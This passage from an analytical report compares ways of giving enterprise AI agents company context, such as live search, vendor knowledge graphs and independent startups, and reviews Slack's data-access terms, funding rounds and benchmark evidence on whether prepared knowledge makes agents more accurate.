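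The remedy is to load tool descriptions only when the agent needs them. At first the model is given one small tool that searches the others. It looks up "Slack messages", for example, and receives the three to five descriptions that fit. Anthropic says this cuts token use by 85%. In its own tests, it also raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy with large sets of tools from 79.5% to 88.1%. *Tool search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for the product, says that models get noticeably worse at picking the right tool once they have more than 30 to 50 tools.

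Search results take up room too. The model can write a short program that calls the tools and filters what they return, so it doesn't have to read every result. For the retries, the program could collect all the messages Levi posted that week and print only those that mention a bank or a transfer. Anthropic reports that this reduced average use on complex research tasks from 43,588 tokens to 27,297, a 37% drop. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives an example of a larger drop, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, but that is a single illustration.

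The company then needs a secure place to run programs a model has written, which adds work and risk. Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026) describes an isolated environment for this, which stays open between calls so the agent can fetch messages once and filter them again later. This helps when a badly chosen filter removes the crucial message before the model sees it.

For longer searches, the main agent can hand part of the work to a second agent with its own context window. The second agent may read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. An agent can also save notes to a file for later sessions. After finding Levi's thread, it could record the bank's limit with a link, so the next agent would not have to repeat the search. But that note would go out of date just as a record in a context layer would.

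Li, Mao and colleagues exported the whole Slack workspace as files and let agents read those instead of searching through MCP. Scores rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points across seven combinations of model and harness, partly because the agents read more of each conversation. With Claude Opus 5.5, the score rose by only one point, but the cost fell by 54%. An export is a copy, however, so a company that used one would lose the current data and built-in permissions that live search provides.

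### How in-house projects have fared

Stanciuc quotes Gwen Cheni of CT Innovations, an investor in Uvi, as saying that most large companies are still far from the goal after a year of funded work. CT Innovations profits if companies buy instead of build. Its sample is probably also skewed, because a company that has solved the problem has less reason to discuss it with an investor in the field. Cheni gives no figures and doesn't say whether these companies tried live search or built their own stores. If they built stores, their difficulties aren't evidence against live search.

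Anthropic's 2026 account of large codebases is more encouraging. At one customer, a couple of engineers built tools and connections before the rollout so they were ready on the first day, and at another, a team did this work. A large retailer connected Claude Code to its internal analytics system so that business analysts could fetch figures without leaving their usual work. But Anthropic chose these examples from its successful customers, left most of them unnamed and gave no measurements. It also warns that use stops growing if no one is responsible for maintaining the set-up.

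Some projects may stall because of the setup around the model. In the PwC test, changing the harness moved the same model's score by 16 points, so a company with a good model can still get poor answers. A company can avoid some of the setup work by starting with a finished agent such as Claude Code and adding connectors, but it still has to decide what the agent should read first and which tools it may use.

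Cognizant's project is better documented and combines both approaches. Its fault-finding agent uses the store and also searches tickets and logs live. Agrawal and colleagues report that the team did not need to design a special data structure before adding any of the 18 services in the store. Other agents use the store to show analysts how the software behaves before the analysts specify new features. Unlike an IT services company, though, an insurer or a retailer may not have engineers to spare for this work.

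## The case for buying context from the makers of work tools and models

An insurer or retailer without engineers to spare probably already pays for Jira, Slack or Microsoft 365. The makers of these tools already have most of what a startup would need to acquire. They store the customer's tickets, messages and documents and enforce the rules on who may read them. The customer has also signed a contract with them and checked their security. They can offer context for agents as a new setting, while a startup has to persuade the customer to trust an unfamiliar company with its private messages.

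Makers of work tools and models can also include context in a price customers already pay. Techzine reports that ServiceNow now gives every customer AI and data integration without a separate licence. A startup would be asking those customers to pay again for something similar.

But no supplier holds all of a company's context. In the payments example, Dana Levi's ticket is in Jira but the reason for it is in Slack. The maker of Jira would need access to a competitor's product to find that reason, just as a startup would.

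### Atlassian's and ServiceNow's graphs

Atlassian, the maker of Jira and Confluence, describes its Teamwork Graph as a map that links work in its own tools with items from GitHub, Google Drive, Salesforce and others through more than 50 connectors. In its example, which is close to Levi's case, three engineers agree on Slack to change how two programs communicate, and the graph links their thread to the code change, the Jira item and the customer who asked for it.

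Agents can reach the graph through an MCP server, which works with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Cursor and Gemini. The server handles more than 5 million calls a day, and nearly a third of them change something, such as a ticket's status. Coding agents can also use a command-line program with 567 commands. Agents can save the links they discover so the next agent doesn't have to find them.

Administrators can have Atlassian index each source for full search, or query it live through MCP if the company doesn't want another stored copy. A customer can therefore get both a context layer and live search from the same supplier. Atlassian says its command-line program produces "44% better answers using 48% fewer tokens" than a model that fetches raw data one tool at a time. The figures come from an internal test, and Atlassian does not describe the questions or the scoring.

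ServiceNow sells software that large companies use to handle IT faults, staff requests and approvals. It announced its Context Engine on 9 April 2026, according to The AI Economy's *ServiceNow’s Context Engine Infuses AI Agents With the Know-How to Act* (2026). ServiceNow's *Autonomy Is Easy. Precision Is Hard* argues that a company's context already exists in years of approvals and escalations, and that rivals who rebuild it by hand spend six months on a model that is then "frozen in time". This is a fair criticism of consultants who map a business manually, but less so of startups whose software reads the records automatically and keeps reading them.

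ServiceNow's Context Engine combines four graphs. The Enterprise Knowledge Graph covers the customer's work and systems, the Security Graph covers who may do what, and the User Graph covers who works with whom. The Decision Graph stores what the customer did and whether it worked. ServiceNow built parts of the engine from acquisitions, including Veza for access rights and Traceloop for records of what agents do. The engine also draws on more than 350 outside systems without copying their data. According to the product page, *Context Engine*, ServiceNow offers it as a service to any outside agent or model.

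ServiceNow says its records show both what happened and why. That is plausible for an approval with a written justification. But if an employee types "approved" and explains the reason to a colleague on the phone, ServiceNow has no better record of the reason than anyone else.

### Products from Microsoft, Slack and the model makers

Microsoft's equivalent is Work IQ, which covers Microsoft 365 and outside systems. Agents can reach it through an MCP server, an ordinary web API, or A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. Microsoft (2026) set Work IQ's general release for 16 June and charges by use, without requiring a licence for Copilot, its AI assistant. Long-running agents also get a workspace in the customer's Microsoft 365 environment for files and unfinished results.

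Slack offers search instead of a graph. Its *Secure Data Connectivity for the Modern AI Era* (2025) announced support for MCP and a Real-time Search API, an interface that lets other software search Slack. An app searches on behalf of a signed-in user and receives only what that user may read.

Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* describes keyword search, which ignores synonyms, and search by meaning. Search by meaning works only if the customer's plan includes Slack AI Search and the agent phrases its query as a question. An agent might find Levi's thread by asking "Why do we limit transfer retries?" but would not find it by sending "transfer retries".

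OpenAI sells context through two products. Company knowledge, a ChatGPT feature, answers employees' questions from connected apps. OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT* lists Asana, GitLab Issues and ClickUp among the early additions. At launch, ChatGPT could not search the web while using the feature. Users see only what they already have access to, and OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default. The other product, Frontier, is for agents. OpenAI says Frontier connects data warehouses, customer records, ticketing tools and internal applications, and also serves agents a company has built itself or bought elsewhere.

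Anthropic relies mainly on connectors. Its directory for Claude includes Slack, Microsoft 365, Google Drive and Notion. Anthropic's *Jedify* shows that the directory also includes one of Uvi's rivals, so customers can add an independent context layer to Claude the same way they add Google Drive. Anthropic has also worked with Salesforce on Claudeforce, which lets people use their Salesforce customer records inside Claude. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) points out that Salesforce still controls the underlying data.

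Google's competing product is Gemini Enterprise, which Maginative's *OpenAI Launches ‘Company Knowledge’ for ChatGPT* describes as a full platform with ready-made agents and shared controls. At the time, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each charged $30 per user per month for their competing products.

### Forrester's argument from existing records

Forrester, a research firm, argues that investors have mistaken an old field for a new one. Since 1987, companies have kept maps of their systems and who owns them, and since the 1990s they have kept databases of their IT equipment. Later software traced how programs call one another and reconstructed workflows from logs. In 2013, technical teams began moving their operational decisions into searchable chat channels. Atlassian already extracts people's motives from Jira records. Jeli, which PagerDuty bought in 2023, recorded who called in whom after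 a system failure, what they tried and why.

Forrester concludes that accounts of decisions exist but are scattered, and that this favours suppliers that already have a map of the company to link them to. A record of Levi's decision is useful only if the software can identify which service it concerns and who is responsible for it. A supplier with an up-to-date list of services can look this up, while a startup has to work it out from names in messages and code.

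The same article also gives reasons to doubt the suppliers. No company builds more than two or three of these layers. One vendor's software may record which programs depend on each other but not their business purpose, and another's may record the workflow but not who owns the services involved. An independent firm could combine the layers. Forrester also says the mapping tradition never captured why people made decisions. If suppliers had the maps for decades without recording the reasons, owning a map is probably not enough.

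Forrester also warns that all such maps go out of date unless people maintain them. This affects Atlassian as much as Uvi, although a supplier that runs the ticketing system at least learns immediately when a ticket changes.

### Ball's case and Foundation Capital's answer

Jamin Ball, a partner at the investment firm Altimeter, defends existing software on different grounds. *Long Live Systems of Record* (2025), an issue of his newsletter Clouded Judgement, concerns "systems of record", the software a company treats as authoritative on a subject, such as its customers or accounts. Suppose an agent must calculate annual recurring revenue for the board. Sales and finance have different figures because they count different things. People can discuss which figure to use, but the agent needs a rule for choosing.

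Ball therefore expects automation to make authoritative records more important. These records would be kept in data warehouses (central databases that collect data from other systems) and in the operational software itself. New rules on top of these systems would specify which figure agents should use. If Ball is right, a company may gain more from tidying its existing systems than from buying a store of past decisions.

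Gupta and Garg replied to Ball ten days later in Foundation Capital's essay on decision traces. They agree that agents need authoritative data but argue that rules cover only the general case. In their example, company policy limits renewal discounts to 10%. An agent finds that a customer has had three serious outages and is threatening to cancel, and that a vice president approved a similar exception the previous quarter. The finance department approves 20%, but the sales system then stores only "20% discount".

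Gupta and Garg say established suppliers can't capture the rest because each sees only its own part of the process. Many of their systems store a deal's current state, not its state when someone made the decision, and data reaches a warehouse only after the decision. They say a startup whose agents do the work sees all the evidence as it is used.

ServiceNow is a partial counterexample. It runs approvals in its own software, and its acquisition of Traceloop lets it record what agents do. Gupta and Garg expected suppliers to make such acquisitions but doubted they would be enough, and neither side has published a test that would settle whether they are. Their argument also supports Uvi less than it supports other startups, because Uvi, as Stanciuc describes it, mostly reads existing records. It is closer to the warehouse in their account than to the agent that grants the discount, although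 it also reads the conversations.

Ball is less confident in the established suppliers than the newsletter's title implies. In Foundation Capital's *Why context graphs are the missing layer for AI*, a podcast with Garg, Ball says most of the classic systems are at risk. Ball compares them to Amadeus, which runs a reservation system for travel agents. Ball estimates that Amadeus is still worth about $30 billion, but that the online travel agencies that won over its end customers are worth hundreds of billions.

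Ball also warns startups in the newsletter that an agent that relies on someone else's data and is easy to remove probably doesn't deserve the valuation of a system of record. A context layer that reads Slack and Jira has the same weakness, because the owners of those tools set the terms of access.

### What Slack and Atlassian let other companies copy

Slack, which Salesforce owns, tightened its terms on 29 May 2025. According to Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025), its Marketplace is the only proper channel for selling apps that use Slack's data, including "custom" apps that customers set up from a vendor's template. The terms applied immediately to new apps and from 30 June to existing ones.

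Slack also slowed down commercial apps outside the Marketplace. Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) limits new installations to one request a minute for channel history, with at most 15 messages per request. The same limits apply to thread replies. Marketplace apps and existing installations of other apps keep their earlier limits. Apps that customers build for themselves can make at least 50 requests a minute, each returning up to 1,000 messages.

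If 300 employees together write 9,000 messages each working day, they produce about 4.5 million in two years. An app limited to 15 messages a minute would need at least 208 days to read them, while the customer's own app could do it in about 90 minutes.

Apps listed on the Marketplace avoid the slow access speed but must still follow the storage rules. The National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) explains that the new terms prohibit bulk exports, lasting copies, indexes and the use of Slack data in large language models. UC Today's *Salesforce Reportedly Blocks Rivals From Using Slack Data* adds that apps can keep messages only temporarily. Glean, which sells search across a company's tools, was affected early and warned customers that they could no longer add Slack data to its indexes or knowledge graphs, CDO Magazine reports.

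In October 2025, Slack (2025) clarified that its rules on distribution beyond an organisation cover third-party apps, not a customer's internal ones. It also added wording on temporary caching and legally required storage. The ban on lasting copies remained, and The AI Economy (2026) was still reporting it in February. Slack prefers that AI products use its Real-time Search API, which is open only to Marketplace and internal apps. Developers may pass the results to a language model as context, but may not store, copy or train on them.

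Slack says that bulk copies can expose sensitive conversations and bypass the membership rules of private channels. That is a real danger, but the restrictions also favour Salesforce, which sells its own agents. Zulip (2025), a competitor of Slack, mocks the official explanation. It quotes Marketplace guidelines that let Slack reject apps that export messages or have fewer than ten active workspaces, a threshold a new startup might not meet. Zulip also says the limits stop customers from building internal tools, but Slack's documentation exempts those tools.

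Atlassian's restrictions are milder because they limit how fast an app can read data but not what it may keep. It began enforcing them on apps for the cloud versions of Jira and Confluence on 2 March 2026. Each request uses up points according to the work it causes, such as how much data it returns. Atlassian says the limits won't noticeably affect the vast majority of apps. One app maker objected strongly in *2026 point-based rate limits*, on Atlassian's developer forum, that if an app's customers share one quota, a large export for one of them could make the app unavailable to all the others for an hour. A context layer makes its largest exports when a new customer joins, so it would have to spread them out.

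Stanciuc does not explain how Uvi connects to Slack, so it is unclear whether any of this affects the company. A product that reads both Jira and Slack could store Jira tickets and code but search Slack live. For Levi's decision, it would store PAY-212 and the code change, then look for the Slack thread each time someone asks. Finding the thread, the most valuable part of the record, would then depend on Slack's search. It is also unclear whether a decision record written by a model counts as a copy of the messages it is based on.

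Alternatively, the customer could build its own Slack app and run the store on its own systems. Slack restricts internal apps far less, but it treats a vendor's template for such an app as commercial distribution, so the customer would have to do the development work itself. A startup might also negotiate an agreement with Slack, but it would then depend on a company that could become its competitor.

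### Whether neutrality is worth paying for

Independent firms reply that a neutral supplier has no reason to favour any one tool or model. According to SiliconANGLE, Jedify argues that companies shouldn't hand their data to the vendors that sell them tokens, because those vendors have different interests. A model maker earns more when agents read more, so it has less incentive to supply a short, precise answer. Uvi argues that a customer can change models and keep its knowledge.

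Established suppliers now offer much the same freedom to switch models. Atlassian serves the same graph to competing models, ServiceNow promises "no vendor lock-in", and Microsoft's Work IQ accepts agents through open protocols. A company using any of these can move from Claude to Gemini without a startup's help. Jedify's objection is stronger when the model maker itself holds the context, as OpenAI does with Frontier.

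A better argument for independence is that companies change work tools. If the payments company replaced Jira with monday.com, an independent store could keep the old decisions and link them to the new tasks. Atlassian's graph might still be useful, but Atlassian would have little reason to serve a customer of its rival well. monday.com also uses Uvi, which may suggest that its own product does not contain all the context its agents need.

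However, a store can be neutral only if the tools' owners let it read their data. Slack's terms apply to third parties in general, so they may also limit what Atlassian can do with Slack threads. Apart from the customer, Slack's owner, Salesforce, has the freest access to those messages.

Customers can also get neutrality without buying a context layer. They can connect one agent to the MCP servers of Slack and Atlassian and let it combine the results, as in live search. According to a16z, fetching information from several applications this way takes time, and the applications may describe the same customer or contract differently. A context layer can resolve those differences in advance, which is a stronger reason to buy one than neutrality.

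a16z doubts, though, that stored context is a lasting advantage, because model makers are building memory into their own products. That doubt deserves some weight, because a16z invests in startups and has an interest in finding them a way to compete. It advises them to specialise in one kind of job, such as legal work, and learn from experts' corrections. Uvi's product, as Stanciuc describes it, is not limited to one profession.

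### Six startups and their investors

Investors have nevertheless backed several independent firms. Kahn (2026) covers Interloom in *Interloom, a startup capturing ‘tacit knowledge’ to power AI agents*, and Chowdhry covers SageOx. Almog (2026) reports Modus's $10 million round in a Hebrew article, *מודוס נחשפת עם גיוס של 10 מיליון דולר*. Metinko (2026) first reported Euno's round in *AI context platform Euno raises $23 million*, and SiliconANGLE's *Euno raises $23M to build the AI-native context brain for autonomous agents* (2026) describes Euno's design.

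| Startup | Date reported (2026) | Amount | Lead investor | Design, as described by the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interloom | 23 March | $16.5 million | DN Capital | Maps how staff solve problems, using support emails, tickets, call transcripts and work orders |
| SageOx | 7 May | $15 million (seed) | Canaan Partners | Turns conversations, chat and coding sessions into structured knowledge shared by people and agents |
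| Jedify | 10 June | $24 million (Series A) | Norwest | Links business data with documents, Slack threads and recordings, and defines terms such as "revenue" |
| Modus | 29 July | $10 million (seed) | Insight Partners | A "context warehouse" for company AI |
| Euno | 9 September | $23 million (Series A) | N47 | Infers from how a company uses its data which data agents can trust |
| Uvi | 14 October | $7.5 million (seed) | CT Innovations and Cardumen | Connects decisions across Slack, Jira, Confluence, code, coding sessions and meeting notes |

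The products overlap less than the shared word "context" suggests. Jedify and Euno mainly help agents choose the right data, which is the problem in Ball's revenue example. Interloom focuses on how experienced staff handle routine cases. SageOx is the closest to Uvi because it also collects decisions from chat and coding sessions. Its seed round was twice the size of Uvi's.

Together the six companies raised $96 million in less than seven months, each from a different lead investor. Jedify and Euno raised Series A rounds, which usually follow a seed round once a startup has something to show, so they had probably convinced investors of some progress. Earlier investors in Interloom, Jedify and Euno also invested again. They knew more about those companies than an outsider would, although existing investors sometimes put in more money to protect their earlier investment.

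Investors were funding the idea before Gupta and Garg popularized it. Jedify raised $8.5 million in 2023, and Interloom announced a $3 million seed round in 2024. Jedify's new investors include the venture arm of Snowflake, a data warehouse company that is also trying to make data usable by agents. At least one established supplier therefore considers an independent context layer worth supporting, perhaps as a partner for its own products.

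None of this shows that the products work. Venture capital funds expect a few successes to make up for many failures, so an investor can back a startup without believing that it will probably succeed. Lists of funding rounds also leave out the startups that investors turned down. And even if customers love a startup's product, Atlassian might later include something like it in Jira at no extra charge, which could leave the startup with little value.

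Sales would be better evidence, but the startups have published little about them. The Next Web notes that Euno has not said how many customers it has, only that it works with some of the largest American companies. SageOx was still working with "early design partners", customers who help shape a product, when it announced its round. Interloom has given the most specific result. It compared millions of support emails at Commerzbank with the bank's internal documentation, and says it cut the gap between documented and actual knowledge from about 50% to 5%. Kahn does not explain how Interloom measured that gap, or whether the bank's agents made fewer mistakes afterwards.

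## Whether prepared knowledge makes agents more accurate

A company that buys a context layer expects its agents to make fewer mistakes. The disputed claim is that an agent given prepared company knowledge completes more tasks correctly than one that searches for itself, when both use the same model and the same sources. If the agent with prepared knowledge also runs a better model, the model may explain its higher accuracy. If its prepared knowledge includes meeting notes that the other agent can't open, the notes may explain the difference, and the company could get the same benefit from a connector that gives the other agent access to them.

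Neither Uvi nor the teams at SAP and Cognizant have published such a comparison, so the available evidence comes from invented companies and open-source software.

### An invented airline with changing rules

*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test so far. A "builder" model received a company's documents, team chats and a few example tickets, and wrote a customer support agent. The company's policies then changed five times, and each time the builder had to update the agent without a list of the changes.

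Most of the test was set at Skyway Air, an invented airline. It started with 10,398 documents and chats, only a small fraction of which contained rules for customer support. Others contained old drafts or out-of-date figures. Each round changed three to nine rules, such as by altering a threshold, removing a rule or adding new ones for children travelling alone.

The finished agents handled 311 tickets. A model played the customer, who often gave important details only when asked. Software then checked the ticketing system, and a ticket passed only if every field, label and payment was right. Six models were builders, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon. The support agents all ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so they differed in what the builders had made.

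Each builder produced six designs. In two, the agent searched the original documents. In the other four, the builder first condensed the documents into linked notes, a knowledge graph or a set of instructions. The table shows the share of tickets that passed across all six builders.

| Design | New rules | Unchanged rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph, followed link by link | 59% | 53% | 55% |
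| Linked notes, searched with command-line tools | 57% | 56% | 51% |
| Condensed instructions, no search | 57% | 54% | 51% |
| Original documents, searched with command-line tools | 56% | 52% | 45% |
| Linked notes, searched through an index | 49% | 45% | 46% |
| Original documents, searched through an index | 47% | 41% | 34% |

The second and fourth rows make the fairest comparison, because those agents had the same search tools and only the material differed. Agents with prepared material scored 1 point higher on new rules, 4 on unchanged rules and 6 on changed ones. Chance could easily explain the 1-point gain and perhaps the 4-point gain. A plausible cause of the 6-point gain is that the original documents still included the old version of a rule, while the builder had overwritten it in the notes.

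Preparation did not make up for poor search, though. On new and unchanged rules, an agent that searched the original documents with command-line tools scored 7 points higher than one that searched prepared notes through an index. The index returned isolated passages without the headings or the word "draft" that would show which page was in force. A company whose agents already search well could therefore lose accuracy by switching to a store that returns only isolated passages.

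The test may also overstate the benefit of preparation. It capped each call to the model at 12,000 tokens, including the search results, while the most advanced models can take in about 80 times as much. The cap hurts an agent that reads long documents more than one that reads short notes. Devanathan and colleagues also ran each combination of builder and design only once and used a model that OpenAI has since surpassed.

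### When the agent has the rule and still fails

The support agent failed four in ten of the airline's tickets even when it had every rule it needed. Sometimes it didn't ask the customer for a crucial detail, and sometimes it took the wrong action despite having all the facts.

Agents that searched the original documents with command-line tools almost never failed because a rule was missing, since every document was still there. Even when the rule was available, they got about four in ten tickets wrong, compared with one in four for agents with condensed instructions. On this test, preparation helped agents apply rules more than it helped them find them. Agents with all the necessary rules passed about seven in ten tickets, but only about one in three if they also held six or more outdated versions of rules.

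A builder can also leave out something the agent needs. DeepSeek's model dismissed the airline's internal chat channels as "distractors", a mistake that would ruin a product like Uvi's, which depends on Slack threads. In another part of the test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 selected files by the date they were last changed and missed dozens of new pages.

Missing information was the worst problem. For a separate set of 67 tickets, Devanathan and colleagues used an invented AI company, Redwood Inference, whose basic documents come from the benchmark by Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues. They deleted decisive parts of two rules, so the correct response was to leave a field alone or pass the ticket to a person. The pass rate fell by a median of 15 points, far more than when they split rules across several pages. One deletion removed the name of the team that handles exports of audit logs. For six of the seven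 builders, the agent then failed every ticket about those exports. It sent customers to a team that appeared only in a retired note and assured them that this was the right place.

This matters for a store of decisions because companies don't record most of their decisions. If Dana Levi had never explained the retry limit, an agent might find a reason in an old document about a different bank and present it as the answer.

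### Context files for coding agents

Context files for coding agents, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, are a simpler case of prepared knowledge. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026), a paper from Yahoo, cites research showing that such files reduce agents' success and raise costs by over 20%.

The original study's claims about success are milder. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on two groups of Python tasks. One group had 300 tasks from popular projects without context files, so the agents wrote their own using the commands their makers recommend. The other had 138 tasks from lesser-known projects whose developers had supplied a context file. Automated tests checked whether the agents' code worked.

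| File written by | Tasks | Change in success | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 300 from popular projects | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| Model | 138 from lesser-known projects | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Developers | 138 from lesser-known projects | +2.4% | 0.21 | up to +19% |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the files had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, so none of the three changes in success is significant. But the developers' files did significantly better than the models' files on the same tasks (p = 0.038). This suggests that it matters who writes the knowledge down, and Uvi, like most context layers, presumably relies on a model to write it.

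The agents read the files and followed them. They used uv, a package tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more of the code, which raised the cost. But project overviews, which most of the model-written files included, did not help the agents reach the right code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that people write the files and include only instructions an agent could not find elsewhere in the project.

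*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on up to 17 real tasks with no context, with a full context file in every session, and with a small wiki they could consult when needed. Claude Code solved 53% of its tasks without context and 56% with either the file or the wiki. Codex solved 59% without context, 57% with the file and 53% with the wiki. With so few tasks, these differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

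Khatri then looked at attempts that had failed only a few tests, where one extra fact might have been enough to pass. In one, the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure, when it should have renewed a login token before it expired. The project's context file would not have prevented this poor design choice. Khatri found the same pattern in the other near misses he examined.

One project's file contained a useful fact: the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Without that fact, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per attempt, compared with 2.4 times with the file and 1.7 times with the wiki. The success rate did not change, and the effect appeared in only one project with one agent. But the fact resembles the knowledge that context-layer companies sell, because it comes from experience and saves the agent from a predictable mistake.

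### What developers put in these files

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey of context files, suggests that they seldom hold this kind of knowledge. It collected 2,303 files from 1,925 open-source repositories and classified the contents of 332. About 76% covered testing, 71% gave details such as coding style, 68% described the software's structure, and only 15% mentioned security. None of the 16 categories was specifically for the reasons behind past decisions, although some reasons may have been counted under other categories.

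Developers had changed between 59% and 67% of the files more than once, depending on the agent, and typically added far more words than they removed. This could let old instructions accumulate, as the outdated rules did in some of the airline's agents.

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues surveyed what developers write in these files and how often they revise it. They did not compare agents with and without the files, so the survey can't show whether the files help. The files also come from public projects, and a company's private files may contain more of its history.

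Bakal argues that the problem is how knowledge is structured, and that it should come in small units that specify what an agent should do, which tools to use and which limits to respect. Yahoo built 87 of these units, and in an anonymous survey, 67 engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. This suggests the engineers had a good experience, but Bakal did not test whether agents got more tasks right. People can also misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

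### Failing to find the evidence and failing to use it

A context layer mainly helps an agent find evidence. If agents usually fail because they reason badly with evidence they already have, better search won't help much. Some benchmarks can distinguish failures to find evidence from failures to reason with it.

The clearest study of whether prepared knowledge makes agents more accurate is *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026). In it, agents handle customer requests at an invented bank with 698 documents on its products and procedures. A task requires about 19 of these documents on average. In one condition the agents search for the documents they need, and in another they receive exactly those documents.

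*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) reproduces the results for each model. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 24.7% of the tasks when it searched with command-line tools and 39.7% when it received the documents. GPT-5.2 rose from 25.5% to 32.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 15.7% to 33.3%. Perfect retrieval would therefore have added 7 to 18 percentage points, but the models would still have failed at least six in ten tasks. A context layer could add more if it also made the rules easier to apply, as the builders' condensed instructions seem to have done at Skyway Air.

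These models are now old. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, lists scores of 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max and 50.7% for Grok 4.6 on a version of the tasks called τ³-Banking. If the versions are comparable, the new models do better without being given the right documents than the 2025 models did with them. A single score for each model doesn't show how much the new models would still gain from receiving the documents.

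*MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used material closer to Uvi's. It contained 7,140 records from 30 simulated projects, including Slack messages, emails, meeting notes and slides, and kept the old versions when people corrected something. Software retrieved a fixed number of records for each of 1,613 questions, so the model could not search again.

The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 52.6% of the questions correctly with 10 records, 68.0% with 50 and 75.9% with 100. The software retrieved 41% of the necessary evidence with 10 records and 65% with 100, so many of the errors with 10 records were failures to find evidence.

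Some errors occurred even though the correct answer was in the conversation. In one example, a team moved a deadline from 1 September to 2 September. When asked for the deadline before the change, the model gave the new one. With 50 records, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 78% of questions that asked for a stated fact, but 56% of those about earlier versions of something. A decision record with dates and a status might help with questions about earlier versions, but Lee and colleagues did not test prepared records. They also did not give the models exactly the evidence they needed, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors came from poor reasoning.

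The most recent models in these tests have a different weakness, which is answering questions that depend on hidden knowledge. In *Era by Eon*, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 25 of 27 questions whose rules were written down when it could run code, and GPT-6 Astra answered 24. On eight questions that depended on hidden knowledge, with three attempts at each, Claude's best total was 18 out of 24 and GPT-6 Astra's was 13.

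Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in all 12 attempts at questions where someone had explained the key fact on a recorded call. Its six failures were all on two questions where several records looked alike. For one of these, the agent had to work out which renewal offer a customer had signed by noticing that only one was still valid on the day of signing. The strongest agents searched least on these two questions and never declined to answer, which suggests that they found a plausible answer and stopped searching.

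A short note could prevent this, for example by identifying which of two lists of planned work the engineers still use. The benchmark's creators say a new employee learns such facts in the first few weeks. They propose running the same agents with and without a written store of those facts, but have not yet done so.

Choubey, Peng and colleagues found in *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (2025) that finding the evidence was the main bottleneck for older models. Their best method averaged 33 out of 100 on questions about 39,190 items from Slack, meetings, documents and GitHub.

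### Why the results differ

Preparation helped somewhat at the invented airline but made no clear difference to coding agents. This may be because an agent always receives the instructions in a context file, even those irrelevant to its task, and may do extra work to follow them. A context layer returns only a few records in response to a query. But Khatri tested both ways of supplying knowledge and found no clear difference, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

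The tasks seem to matter more. Nobody can settle an airline refund correctly without knowing the airline's rule, and Devanathan and colleagues gave Skyway Air its own thresholds and deadlines so that a model couldn't guess them. The coding tasks, by contrast, came from public Python projects. Models learn a lot about Python in training, and much of the information they needed for these tasks was in the code.

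The tests also measured different things. An agent passed a coding task if the software worked. Software would still work after a change like the one to Levi's retry limit, so a context layer that prevented the change would not raise the agent's score on this kind of test.

Irrelevant text can also mislead a model, although strong models seem to cope better. In the test by Lee and colleagues, one small model's accuracy fell from 25% to 22% when it received 100 records instead of 50, even though the larger set contained more of the evidence. At Redwood Inference, adding dozens of unrelated documents did not reduce accuracy because the builders read everything and discarded what they didn't need. That would be much harder with a real company's files than with a few dozen pages.

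### A fair test of Uvi's claim

One of Uvi's customers could test the claim on its own work. It would run the same agent, with the same model and instructions, in three conditions:

1. The agent searches Slack, Jira, the code and the other sources directly.
2. The agent can do the same and can also query Uvi's store, built from those sources alone.
3. The agent receives the relevant records, chosen by hand, at the start of each task.

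The first two conditions test Uvi's claim. The third shows how much an agent could gain from perfect retrieval. If the third condition barely beats the first, finding evidence is not what limits the agent, and the company may do better to wait for a stronger model.

Employees who know the history would choose the tasks after Uvi had finished building the store, so Uvi couldn't prepare for them. Most tasks should depend on past decisions, some of which have since changed. A few should depend on a decision nobody recorded, to test whether the agent admits it doesn't know. Others should need no history, to show whether the extra text does any harm.

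The agent in the first condition must also get the same instruction to look for earlier decisions before it changes anything. Otherwise the store might appear better only because its agent had a reminder. Judges shouldn't know which condition produced each result. They should also record whether the necessary evidence entered the context window, to distinguish a failed search from poor reasoning.

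Khatri estimates that a comparison like his needs about 120 to 200 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and repeating the same few tasks adds little. Detecting a 5-point difference, which is closer to the gain from preparation at Skyway Air, would take roughly four times as many tasks.

Atlassian already offers customers a simpler version of such a test for its Teamwork Graph. It tells them to use the same agent throughout, so that only access to the graph changes. Customers can use Atlassian's recommended questions or write their own, which is the better choice because a vendor has an incentive to recommend questions that suit its product.

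## What an answer costs and how long it takes

A context layer could be worth buying even without making agents more accurate, if it helped them reach the same answers for less money or in less time. According to Stanciuc, Uvi says that in its own test of cost and speed, "company-built agents" running on the same model cost about eight times as much as its product and took more than twice as long to respond. Uvi estimates that an answer costs $0.75 to $1.41 with those agents and $0.10 to $0.16 with its product.

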